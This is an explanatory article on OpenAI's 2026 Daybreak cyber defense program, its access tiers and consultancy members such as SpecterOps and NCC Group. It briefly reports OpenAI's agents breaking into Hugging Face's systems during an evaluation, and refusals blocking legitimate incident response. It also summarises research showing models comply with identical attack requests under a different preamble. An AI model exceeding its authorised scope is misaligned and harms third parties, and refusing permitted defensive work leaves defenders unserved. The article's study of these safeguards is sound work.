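# The Daybreak Defense Network and its early security-firm members

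## What security consultancies do, and why they needed special access to AI models

The Daybreak Defense Network is a group of security companies and consultancies that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, allows to use its cybersecurity models in work for their customers. It is part of Daybreak, the cyber defense initiative OpenAI launched on 11 May 2026. Some members sell security products, while others are consultancies, which other organizations pay to test, investigate and help repair their computer systems. Much of a consultancy's work is attacking systems with the owner's permission, but AI developers had built their most capable models, and the controls around them, to refuse help with attacks. This conflict is older than Daybreak, and OpenAI first tried to deal with it through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

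### What a client buys

The best-known service is the penetration test, an authorized attempt to find and prove weaknesses in agreed systems within an agreed time. NIST, the US standards institute, described it in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) as testing in which assessors mimic real attacks, often against live systems and data. In most of these tests, assessors look for combinations of weaknesses that give an intruder more access than any single weakness would.

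Clients can also buy something shallower or something much longer. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, interviewed twelve professional testers, mostly in Central Europe, about the jobs they take on. A vulnerability assessment covers many machines quickly and looks for known flaws, while a penetration test goes deep into one target. In red teaming the attackers have a mission, such as reaching a company's source code, and may take any route the client permits, including deceiving employees. The client's defenders do not know about the exercise, so it also tests whether they notice. The interviewees gave these typical sizes:

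| Service | Days of effort | Testers | Hidden from the defenders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessment | 2 to 4 | One | Not usually |
| Penetration test | 5 to 10 | One or two | Sometimes |
| Test from inside the client's network | 7 to 10 | One or two | Sometimes |
| Test of industrial control systems | 7 to 10 | One or two | Never |
| Red teaming | 30 or more | Three or four | Always |

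In purple teaming, the attackers work openly with the defenders. The attackers run a technique, the defenders check whether their monitoring detected it, and the two groups adjust the monitoring and try again. Incident response starts after a real break-in. Consultants work out how the intruder got in and what the intruder reached, then remove the intruder and help restore the systems. The other services usually include remediation advice on how to close a weakness with a patch, a changed setting or some other control.

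### The stages of a penetration test

Before a test begins, the client's management approves it, and the two sides agree on a scope, the written list of systems, actions and times that the client has authorized. The client may forbid certain tools or restrict testing to certain hours. NIST advises testers to check that every public address on the list belongs to the client, since a mistake would mean attacking someone else's system.

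The next step is reconnaissance, in which testers collect the names of machines and employees, see which network services respond, and note which software versions are running. They then compare their findings with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own experience. Scanning programs automate part of this work but raise many false alarms, and the databases don't cover software that a client wrote for itself.

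Penetration testing differs from scanning in its validation stage, when the tester exploits a suspected weakness to confirm that it exists. For example, if a website seems to pass a visitor's text straight into a database query, the tester types in a database command and sees whether it runs. A successful attack often reveals new systems, so the tester returns to reconnaissance. Validation is also the riskiest stage for the client, because a real attack can damage the client's systems. Afterwards, the testers write a report that describes each weakness, rates its risk and suggests a fix. Once the client has made the repairs, the testers repeat the attack to confirm that the fixes work.

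Happe and Cito's interviews indicate that most of the skilled effort comes in the middle of the test, though the researchers did not time the stages. Web testers spent the most time on authorization testing, in which they log in as one user and try to reach another user's data. This is slow because the tester has to know or guess who should see what. Testing the interfaces that programs use to exchange data was also tedious, mainly because clients document them badly. On internal networks, testers searched shared folders by hand for passwords and other useful files. Tools already handled the standard flaws well. Rapid7's *Under the Hoodie 2019* (2019), based on the security company's own engagements, adds that planning and reconnaissance took a significant portion of testers' time, though only 42 engagements had the necessary details.

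AI researchers have mostly worked on the middle stages of penetration testing. *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (2025), a review, found that most studies dealt with discovery and that exploitation was the next most common subject. It counted only seven papers on preparation and five on reporting.

The limited hours of skilled testers restrict how much testing anyone can buy. In Rapid7's survey of 206 engagements from June 2019 to June 2020, even the busiest tester took part in fewer than 25 tests a year. NIST suggested that one test a year might be enough, given the cost and the risk. Fixing the weaknesses takes little of the tester's time but can take months. According to the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026*, which covers more than 16,500 tests by the company Cobalt, the best teams resolved half of their high-risk findings in 10 days, while the slowest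 tenth took 249 days. A tool that only finds weaknesses faster would not shorten that delay.

By early 2026 AI models could do a fair amount of the middle work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety assessment of a programming model, reports that the model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks. In one, it noticed that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, reverse-engineered it and used a flaw in it to take control of the server. Consultancies charge for this kind of work. However, one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass, and the simulated networks lacked the defenses of a well-protected company.

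### Why a tester and a criminal look alike

Security skills are dual-use, meaning they serve both defense and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from an owner preparing a patch or from someone planning a break-in.

An answer can do more harm the closer it comes to a working attack. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) divide requests into three tasks and illustrate them with an old flaw in PHP, a programming language used for websites. The first task is to analyze the flaw, explaining that one PHP function handles errors badly and can write outside its allotted memory. The second is to write a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw and crashes PHP. The third is to write an exploit that uses the flaw to take control of the server remotely. They hold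 that every safety-aligned model should refuse the third task. But a penetration tester whose client has signed off on the scope of the test may need exactly that task done, since a crash does not show the client what an intruder could reach.

Some experimental evidence supports their caution, suggesting that a proof of concept can give an attacker most of a working attack. Saebo and colleagues asked two AI models to write exploits, with and without a working proof of concept to start from. When the proof already gave an attacker strong control, it raised one model's successes from 11 of 24 to 18. When the proof was close to being an attack in itself, it raised the other model's successes from 15 of 27 to 26.

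A criminal can give an AI model the same explanation for a request as a legitimate security tester. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download the files and erase the logs. All three refused when the request had one preamble and complied when it had another, although the requested actions were identical. They conclude that developers should judge a request by its technical content instead of its stated purpose. That makes a policy harder to get around with a false explanation, but it gives an honest tester no way to get a different answer than a criminal who makes the same request.

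Being honest about authorization could make a refusal more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a student competition in which every participant was defending a network. The models, which date from 2024, refused more often when the student mentioned being authorized, and less often once the researchers removed the mention. Saebo and colleagues tried a similar preamble on five models from 2026, in which the user claimed to be testing a client's systems. Three of the models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 became less helpful with safe requests, and GPT-5.6 Terra became more willing to carry out dangerous ones, which is what developers fear will happen if models take users at their word.

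### Refusals in the model and filters around it

Developers train AI models to decline certain requests, in which case the model writes the refusal as its answer. They also run separate programs that screen the user's request and the model's output, and these can block an answer the model would otherwise have given.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk dual-use work. For high-risk work, such as complex exploitation, the model was meant to give the most useful answer it could while leaving out the dangerous part. It was meant to refuse harmful actions, such as stealing credentials, or steer away from them. At least in early 2026, then, refusal was only one of the ways the model was meant to handle security requests.

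OpenAI placed a two-step filter around the model. A fast classifier picked out anything about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then sorted that material by risk. OpenAI set the filter to miss as little as possible and accepted that this would cause false alarms. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second step caught 88.8% of the risky answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky. According to the developer page *Cyber Safety*, when the filter was triggered, OpenAI could send the request to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. By July 2026, a check could also delay or withhold an answer, according to the help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

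The difference between a filter and a trained refusal matters to a consultancy because a developer can loosen a filter for one customer without changing the model, but has to retrain the model to change a trained refusal. Saebo and colleagues found that filters and switches to weaker models accounted for 99.5% of the refusals they recorded from seven closed models (those available only through the developer's service). Five of the seven refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit. The researchers stopped each run at the first filter message, however, so the 99.5% figure doesn't show what the models would have done with the filters off.

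Filters can also interrupt a job partway through. GPT-5.6 Terra had processed an average of about 367,000 tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write, before a refusal ended the task. Refusals have also hindered emergency response. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leading models would not help Hugging Face's responders with critical parts of the defense, so the responders switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those models rarely refuse requests, including requests from attackers. The strongest practical argument against strict refusals is that a criminal can switch to another model, while a consultancy that has promised its client to use approved tools may not be able to.

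### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI responded by checking users through Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot based on identity and trust that it announced on 5 February 2026. It also committed $10 million in credits for defenders to spend on its models. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a level at which a model could remove existing limits on the scale of attacks. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

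Logged-in users had the model's advanced abilities by default, under monitoring. Those who often used the high-risk functions had to verify their identity to keep them, which individuals could do online. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, wrote that users submitted a photo of a government-issued identity document and the company Persona processed it. A business could request access for a whole team through its OpenAI representative, and researchers who needed even more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only program.

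OpenAI's supported uses included penetration testing, red teaming, malware analysis, and studying ways to evade detection. Even for verified users, OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorized testing, and it continued to monitor their activity. Red teaming can closely resemble some of these prohibited activities, since it may include setting up hidden access and covert channels inside the client's network.

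During the pilot, OpenAI hoped that very few users would need to join. On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with several tiers of access. Ordinary approved users could use existing models with fewer interruptions from the safeguards. Users in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. It could also analyze compiled programs without their source code, which helps testers whose clients cannot supply it. OpenAI first offered the model to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

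OpenAI expanded access on the principle that risk depends on the user and the use as well as on the model. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) described a shift away from restricting what models can do and toward verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI had acknowledged in February that a criminal might pass the vetting, or a banned user might return under a new name. It therefore wanted to see how people used the models, and it warned that it might limit access for customers whose arrangements prevented it from keeping their data. That condition is awkward for consultancies, which handle confidential details of their clients' weaknesses.

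Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organizations that had signed up. Most were banks, technology companies or vendors of security products, but the list included SpecterOps, a consultancy that tests other companies' defenses. A bank in the program could use the model on its own systems, but a consultant nearly always works on someone else's. By June, OpenAI's help page for the program limited its use to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit authorization to test. Consultancies therefore usually need a client's authorization, and a photo of the tester's passport cannot show that the client has signed an agreement on what may be tested.

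## May and June 2026: from a list of launch partners to a formal program

OpenAI launched Daybreak on 11 May 2026, less than a month after it named 17 organizations in Trusted Access for Cyber. The initiative combined OpenAI's models and access controls with Codex, its programming agent, which carries out long tasks largely on its own. According to Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), Daybreak would identify the most serious weaknesses in a customer's software, write and test patches in the customer's own code, and return evidence fit for an audit. Companies could also request a scan from OpenAI without going through a partner.

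### Three levels of access

OpenAI offered its models at three levels, which it had set out four days earlier in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

| Option | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | General work and programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | More precise, for verified defenders in authorized environments | Code review, sorting vulnerabilities by urgency, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking patches |
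| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Most permissive, with stronger identity checks and account controls | Authorized red teaming, penetration testing and controlled validation |

OpenAI illustrated the differences with a critical flaw in React Server Components, software that many websites run on. When a user asked for a working attack, either a filter blocked standard GPT-5.5 or the model offered something safer, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the attack and a vulnerable practice server to try it on. When the user then asked to run a harmless command on a live website through the flaw, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access offered only defensive checks. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the live site and, in a test, used it to take over the practice server.

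Penetration testers routinely do this last kind of work, so GPT-5.5-Cyber suited consultancies best. In May it was also the hardest option to get, because OpenAI was previewing it with a limited group of defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained the preview model mainly to refuse less, and it was not supposed to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

### What "partner" meant in May

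CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* listed eight companies at the launch: Akamai, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Oracle, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. All eight mainly sell technology or security products, and none is a specialist testing consultancy.

Reports differed on what these companies had joined. CyberScoop said they were already working within Trusted Access for Cyber, Cybersecurity Dive said several were already using the technology, and IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* called them launch partners. OpenAI's launch page, *Frontier AI for cyber defenders*, referred to "our partners across the security flywheel" without defining the term. The post of 7 May had explained the flywheel as a cycle in which researchers report a flaw, developers' tools keep vulnerable code out of new software, monitoring products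 look for attacks, and network companies block likely attacks until the fixes arrive.

That explanation gave each company a place in the cycle but left open whether the companies could use the models on behalf of their customers. The early endorsements don't make this clear either. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, spoke mostly about how GPT-5.5 was changing Cisco's own development and operations. When the formal program began in June, TrendAI (2026), a security vendor, described it as an expansion from internal testing to a selected group of defenders. This suggests that the earlier partners had mostly been testing the models in-house.

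The partners were also free to work with OpenAI's competitors. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are also launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which gives selected organizations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive work. The two companies' models performed about equally well on security tasks. IDM reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest set of hacking exercises and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two.

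Security vendors also had a practical reason to keep two suppliers. Anthropic's cyber-capable models had been sidelined by 22 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026).

### Who would do the work around the model

A company that buys access to a model still has to connect it to its systems, train its staff and install patches. Jeff Pollard, an analyst at Forrester, doubted that AI companies wanted to do that work. In comments that Cybersecurity Dive published after the launch, he said they need people to buy subscriptions and use tokens, and Daybreak was one way to get them to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just announced consulting businesses, which Pollard took as a sign that the developers would rather supply the AI and let others do "the enablement work" of helping customers use it.

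Customers had reason to ask about cost. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* estimated that one thorough scan of a large company's code could plausibly consume millions of tokens, and OpenAI had not published a price for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The evidence for Pollard's view of enablement is weaker. OpenAI launched its consulting business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, on the same day as Daybreak. Its engineers work inside customers' organizations to build AI systems, which is enablement work by most definitions. By July the company had agreed to buy two firms, Tomoro and Northslope. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) presented the Northslope deal as part of AI companies' move into work they had traditionally left to consultancies.

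Pollard's reading fits security work better. John Watts, an analyst at Gartner, another research firm, told Cybersecurity Dive that customers would need to put resources into OpenAI's scanning tool and into testing patches, installing them and removing any that cause problems. Six weeks after the launch, OpenAI created a program for other companies to bring its models to their customers.

### The June program and its central rule

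Check Point, which sells firewalls and other security products, announced two approvals in June. On 10 June, Check Point (2026) reported that OpenAI had approved it for Trusted Access and accepted it into Daybreak. On 22 June, Check Point announced that it could build OpenAI's models into its products and managed services. The company called this a shift from using the models internally to placing them inside its customers' defenses.

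The second approval came through the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which OpenAI started that day. The standard Trusted Access contract, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, shows why vendors needed this approval. As it stood by August, the addendum lets a company use the models only through its own staff and forbids it to share or sell the capabilities to others without OpenAI's written consent. A vendor on these terms could examine its own code with GPT-5.5 but would need further permission to put the model into a product. The contract is less clear about a consultant who operates the model personally and gives the client only a report.

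OpenAI stated the program's central rule in its 22 June post, *Daybreak* (2026): members could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in their products and services, but only the members, not their customers, would have direct access to the model. The program's web page, *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, later described two ways for customers to benefit from the model's work. In a product integration, the member builds approved functions into its software, and the customer sees selected results. In a managed service, the member's trained staff operate the model, and the customer receives the outcome. Companies could apply, but OpenAI did not promise them admission, access to a model or a date by which they could sell anything.

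The June post showed the logos of 28 companies, including all eight from May except Oracle. The newcomers included large advisory firms and two specialist testing consultancies, NCC Group and SpecterOps. The program was separate from the OpenAI Partner Network, a general scheme for companies that sell and install OpenAI's technology. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools* (Millares, 2026) dates that network to 14 June.

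The choice of model was a drawback for the testing firms. OpenAI specified GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for members' products and services, and kept GPT-5.5-Cyber for verified defenders whose authorized work required it. The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, released on the same day as the program, was more capable as well as more permissive. On a test called ExploitGym, it turned known vulnerabilities into working attacks in 39.5% of cases, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not explain in its post whether a consultancy could use the stronger model on a client's systems.

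### What three members announced

Darktrace gave the clearest account of how the rule would work in a product. Its products learn how an organization's computers and users normally behave and flag unusual activity. According to Digital IT News' *Darktrace Joins OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program*, the company planned to use OpenAI's models to explain how an incident could affect the customer's business. Security staff often face more alerts than they can investigate, and these explanations would help them start with the incidents most likely to affect revenue or operations.

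Darktrace promised "constrained inputs" and "bounded outputs", and said customers would not be able to use the model as a general-purpose security assistant. It didn't define these terms, but if a payroll server started sending data to an unfamiliar address, for example, Darktrace's software would probably choose which facts about the incident to pass to the model, and the customer would get back an assessment of the incident's importance. The customer would probably have no way to ask the model for an attack on the server. This was still a plan in June, when Darktrace was evaluating ways to use the models and its chief executive, Ed Jennings, said the company was "exploring" the combination.

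Check Point was similarly cautious in its announcement, although the headline was about embedding OpenAI's models in its products. The company was still identifying which uses would bring customers measurable value. It described the rollout as "deliberately gradual", starting with tightly controlled defensive uses and expanding only as the protections against misuse proved effective. By December, OpenAI's partner page, *Daybreak Defense Network*, described both companies as using OpenAI's models in their products.

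SonicWall's plan was more ambitious. The company sells firewalls and related services to small and mid-sized businesses, entirely through other companies. On 24 June, SonicWall (2026) announced that it would bring OpenAI's technology to these businesses through more than 17,000 resellers, distributors and managed service providers (companies that run security for others). It argued that a manufacturer with 200 employees faces the same AI-assisted attackers as a global bank, with a fraction of the budget. The first features were to help manage security policies, sort alerts and fix problems.

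Most of this, too, was still planned. SonicWall wrote at one point that the AI capabilities were "now embedded" in services its resellers already delivered, but elsewhere it placed the features on a "near-term" roadmap. Its chief executive, Paul Ilse, said SonicWall was working toward equal protection for small companies. The announcement originally named GPT-5.5-Cyber in three places as the model SonicWall was using, but the company later changed each mention to GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI had specified for the program.

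SonicWall often sells to the businesses it protects through service providers, and it is unclear how the rule applies to those providers. SonicWall planned to put the features into tools that the providers use, but it did not say whether their staff could give the model instructions. If only members keep direct access, SonicWall would have to treat a non-member provider as a customer and show it only results.

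### What the rule achieves and what it costs

The rule limits how many people can instruct the model. Check Point alone protects more than 100,000 organizations. If each had its own access, OpenAI would have to verify them all and watch for misuse by their employees. Under the program, OpenAI can vet Check Point, which then controls what its customers can do. In a product like the one Darktrace described, a criminal who becomes a customer can't simply tell the model a convincing story about being authorized.

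That protection is weaker in a consultancy. The tester still gives the model instructions, and OpenAI depends on the firm to check that the client owns the systems or has permission to have them tested.

OpenAI also gets a known company to hold accountable. Under the standard Trusted Access contract, a company is responsible for all activity on its approved accounts. If a third party brings a claim over use that breaks the terms, the company must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on its liability. OpenAI can suspend access at its own discretion without a refund. If program members' contracts have similar clauses, members have a strong financial reason to keep customers from using the model's more dangerous functions.

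But the customer can't check the model's work independently. Someone with direct access can ask the same question in different words, or test whether the model finds a known flaw in a system. A member's customer receives only the result and, unless the member discloses more, doesn't know what information the model had, whether a safeguard stopped it partway, or how much a human expert corrected. OpenAI said in June that it would work with members on safeguards, monitoring and preventing abuse, but its description of the program included no way for customers to check the quality of the results.

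The loss matters more for some results than for others. When penetration testers find a weakness, the client can have someone repeat the attack without the model. It is much harder to check a report that they found nothing, or a judgment that one incident threatens revenue more than another. Hiring a second member for comparison may not help much, because both could be relying on GPT-5.5 and miss the same things.

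Under the rule, a customer can still apply for Trusted Access itself, but it would then need people who can operate the models and judge their output. Many organizations hire security companies because they lack such people. In August, OpenAI presented the program in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* as a way for organizations to benefit without running specialized cyber AI programs of their own.

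## The first consultancies: NCC Group, SpecterOps and the large advisory firms

In the same August post, OpenAI named nine consultancies that could bring its models to customers: Accenture, IBM, Capgemini, Cognizant, EY, KPMG, PwC, NCC Group and SpecterOps. NCC Group intended to study the model before using it for clients, while SpecterOps already had particular problems it wanted help with. The larger firms mostly wanted to put the models into security services they run for clients.

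### NCC Group starts with research

The British firm NCC Group (2026) announced on 22 June that it would get a version of GPT-5.5 set up for exploring security work. Its technical staff would assess the model and report back to OpenAI, starting with internal research on security testing data in controlled environments. The firm mentioned only "potential future benefits" for clients. Its chief executive, Mike Maddison, said it was researching ways to apply GPT-5.5 to its services.

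NCC Group did not describe the data or the experiments. Records of finished penetration tests would suit this kind of research, because the firm already knows what its testers found. Researchers could give the model the same code or network scans, count how many of the known weaknesses it reports, and check whether its other findings are real. But old records can't show whether the model would stay within the agreed scope or crash a client's live server. They are also confidential, so the firm would probably have to remove identifying details or ask its clients for permission before sending them to OpenAI's model.

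The project may have been small. NCC Group devotes more than 1,000 days a year to all its research, roughly the work of four or five full-time people.

By August, OpenAI was presenting NCC Group as one of the partners that could help customers with penetration testing, red teaming and incident response, "depending on the engagement". OpenAI did not say which firm offered which service, so a client could not tell from its post whether NCC Group had moved from research to paid work.

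### SpecterOps and the BloodHound graph

SpecterOps, an American company, sells testing services and a product called BloodHound Enterprise. According to its *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026), OpenAI named it a partner for continuous red teaming of OpenAI itself in March 2025, well before Daybreak. SpecterOps also helped build the 32-step simulated attack that the UK AI Security Institute used to test GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. This history gave the company a commercial reason to speak well of the models and more experience with them than most new members had.

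BloodHound represents an organization's accounts and permissions as a graph, a set of points with arrows between them. Each point is an item such as a user, group, computer or application. An arrow means that whoever controls the first point can get some control over the second. For example, a user may belong to a group, the group may have administrator rights on a computer, and that computer may hold the login details of a user with more access. An attack path is a chain of these arrows from something the attacker already controls to something valuable.

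The arrows often cross from one company's software to another's. In April, SpecterOps (2026) gave the example of a developer's account whose permissions on GitHub, a site for storing code, expose the passwords used to build software. A helpdesk role might likewise give access to Okta, a service that manages employees' logins. Each permission can look reasonable until someone traces the whole chain. BloodHound began with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a company network, and gained support for Okta, GitHub and Mac computers earlier in 2026 (Techzine, *BloodHound sniffs out attack paths in Okta, GitHub, and Mac environments*, 2026).

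When it joined the partner program on 22 June, SpecterOps (2026) estimated that a large organization may have billions of attack paths. Its chief technology officer, Jared Atkinson, wrote that BloodHound already maps the paths well and that the remaining problem is deciding which to close first. He argued that a path's length is a poor guide to its priority because attackers take the path that works, which depends on which passwords they can reach, which systems the defenders monitor, and which permissions become dangerous only in combination.

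### Why an attacker might take the longer path

An example from a small invented company shows the difference. An attacker has stolen the password of Ana, who works in sales, and wants to reach the payroll database. The graph has six points: Ana's account, a backup server, the helpdesk group, the account of Ben, a former contractor, a build server that assembles and installs the company's software, and the payroll database.

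| From | To | What the arrow means | What the attacker would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's account | Backup server | Ana still has administrator rights from an old project | Every login sets off an alert |
| Backup server | Payroll database | The server stores a database password | Little resistance |
| Ana's account | Helpdesk group | Ana covers for a colleague on holiday | Nothing unusual to notice |
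| Helpdesk group | Ben's account | Helpdesk staff can reset Ben's password | Ben left in spring and won't complain |
| Ben's account | Build server | Ben can change the programs it runs | Such changes happen every day |
| Build server | Payroll database | The server stores a password for installing updates | It connects to the database every night |

The shorter path goes through the backup server and takes two steps. The other takes four and goes through the helpdesk group, Ben's account and the build server. A program that ranks paths by length would put the backup server path first.

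Now suppose the attacker has only a 10% chance of getting past the backup server before the security team reacts, and a 90% chance of reaching the database after that. The short path then works 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% of the time. If each step of the longer path succeeds 90% of the time, the whole path works 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 66% of the time, so a careful attacker would choose it.

Ordinary software could do this multiplication if it had the percentages, but nobody has them for millions of arrows. SpecterOps wants a model to help fill this gap. The model would have to infer from the circumstances that a login to the backup server is risky and that a password reset on Ben's account would go unnoticed. SpecterOps did not explain in June where the model would get these facts. If nobody has recorded that Ben left, the model can only guess, and a well-written explanation may make the guess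 hard to spot.

SpecterOps wanted AI agents working with BloodHound to identify which paths carry the most risk, explain why, and suggest changes that would remove them. In this example, a sensible change would be to disable Ben's account, but someone must first check that no nightly job still runs under his name. Removing the payroll password from the build server would also break the path, but it would stop updates to the payroll software. Atkinson left it to people to choose between these changes and to decide how much risk the organization can accept.

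Someone must also decide what to do about the short path, which stays open after Ben's account is gone. An intruder who doesn't mind being noticed could copy the payroll data before anyone responds. Whether the alert is enough protection depends on who is on duty to read it at night, which a graph of permissions doesn't show.

Atkinson was less clear about whether practitioners or the model should predict the attacker's behavior. He listed this among the strengths of experienced practitioners, but he also wrote that the new features would be useful only if the model could "reason from intent". One test would be to give the model and SpecterOps's own red team the same network and compare their rankings, but SpecterOps did not report such a comparison in June.

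A good ranking would also help an intruder, because it would list the best routes through the company. SpecterOps said it was working with OpenAI on standards for access, output and monitoring in security products with built-in AI.

Some fixes close many attack paths at once. Frank (2026), in *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI’s Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, calls the places where paths meet "choke points". If 200 employees could reach Ben's account through the helpdesk group, and the build server held passwords for 85 systems, then 200 × 85 = 17,000 paths would run through that one account. This helps explain a company figure, reported by Techzine, that fixing one critical weakness blocks more than 17,000 attack paths on average. The figure is a poor measure of risk, because an attacker might never use most of those paths.

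### Finding enclaves and taking apart attackers' tools

SpecterOps also wanted AI to find enclaves, which are groups of related systems that need to be protected together. Its example was the systems that handle payment card data, which should sit in a clearly defined part of the network but may be scattered across several parts after a few acquisitions and migrations. The people who made those decisions have often left, and few wrote down their reasons. SpecterOps was exploring whether automated analysis could find related systems and concentrations of permissions, so that the people choosing fixes would know what the network really looks like.

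GhostWorks, the company's AI research lab, was separately using OpenAI's models to automate the reverse engineering of attackers' tools. Analysts take malicious programs apart to learn how they work and how they hide from security products, then write rules to detect them. Of the three projects, this one has the least to do with BloodHound, and it ran inside the lab instead of in a product.

All of these were aims in June, when SpecterOps introduced GhostWorks. The company promised to publish its results over the following weeks and months, and expected some experiments to end as documented failures. In late August, Jason Frank, the chief operations officer, still described the Daybreak work as under way. In a statement for OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, Atkinson credited GPT-5.6-Cyber with speeding up the company's vulnerability research, which is different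 work from ranking attack paths.

In July, SpecterOps introduced BloodHound Hunter, an interface that lets security teams use the attack path graph in their own AI-assisted work (Help Net Security, *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security*, 2026). The product is close to the June plans, but it is unclear whether SpecterOps's access to OpenAI's models contributed to it.

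At an August event hosted by SpecterOps, Robby Winchester, who runs the firm's services business, said he expected less restricted models to help red teams find ways to exploit weaknesses, write test malware and sort through large amounts of data. CyberWire's *Frontier models and the future of cyber defense* (2026) records the event.

In October, SpecterOps and OpenAI launched a training course as part of the Daybreak Defense Network. *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes eight hours of practical work on testing and defending AI systems, with access to Codex and OpenAI's latest models. The course teaches skills to other practitioners, as SpecterOps had promised, but it doesn't show how the models performed on a client's network.

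SpecterOps made the clearest move toward client work on 5 November, when it announced that it had joined the OpenAI Partner Network and would bring Daybreak Red to large organizations for authorized security testing and vulnerability research (SpecterOps, 2026). Daybreak Red is the more tightly controlled of the two access levels that OpenAI introduced in August.

Five days later the company presented an AI assistant that fits this kind of testing. *Sage* (Van Tuyl, 2026) describes an open-source tool for tests that assume an attacker is already inside the network. The tool plans tasks, consults BloodHound and waits for the tester's approval. It is built into Mythic, SpecterOps's software for controlling computers during a test. Sage shows how a tester could keep control of an AI agent, but it has no established link to the Daybreak models.

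### The large advisory firms

The seven large firms reach far more clients than NCC Group or SpecterOps, and many of their security contracts are for managed services that run for months or years. These contracts suit OpenAI's access rule because the firms' staff already do the work.

IBM's plan was the most concrete. On 22 June, IBM (2026) launched a service, available that day, that uses OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in a client's applications. The models examine the code, identify the parts most likely to contain exploitable flaws, and help validate the findings. A client can start with a few important applications and later move to continuous monitoring as its code changes.

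IBM said the service runs within the client's environment and has read-only access to the code. It therefore can't change a program by mistake, but someone else has to install any repair. IBM also promised "bounded execution" without defining it. Presumably this limits what the system can run while it checks a weakness. IBM did not explain how much of a client's code would reach OpenAI, which is one of the first things a bank would want to know.

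Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat to repair open-source software, was to use OpenAI's models alongside those of other developers.

Cognizant, an IT services company, started with its own software. On 2 July, Cognizant (2026) announced that its security teams were using GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access on the company's products and internal code. They used it to review code, sort and validate suspected weaknesses, and check proposed changes before adding them to a program. People checked the output at every step. Cognizant has more than 5,000 security professionals, so it could gain a lot of experience from this work.

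All the internal uses Cognizant named involve software code, but its client services also include threat hunting (searching a network for hidden intruders) and incident response. Its own trial, as described, therefore supports only part of what it was selling. Cognizant did not say how many flaws its teams had found or fixed, and IBM gave no results for its service either.

PwC began more cautiously. On 9 July, it said it was "exploring opportunities" to use OpenAI's technology in managed security services, and it listed possible uses such as sorting alerts and summarizing incidents (PwC, 2026). It did not name Daybreak. By early December, PwC was advertising services that could use OpenAI's models for red teaming and penetration tests. It also claimed fewer false alarms and faster risk reduction, but gave no figures for either.

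KPMG's US firm made its announcement on 21 July as part of a broader alliance with OpenAI that mostly concerned business software. The firm said it would help integrate the models into future security products but did not name a specific service (KPMG, 2026). It also warned that companies it audits might not be allowed to buy some or all of the services. Auditors have to stay independent of the companies they audit, so these clients may need to use another member of the program.

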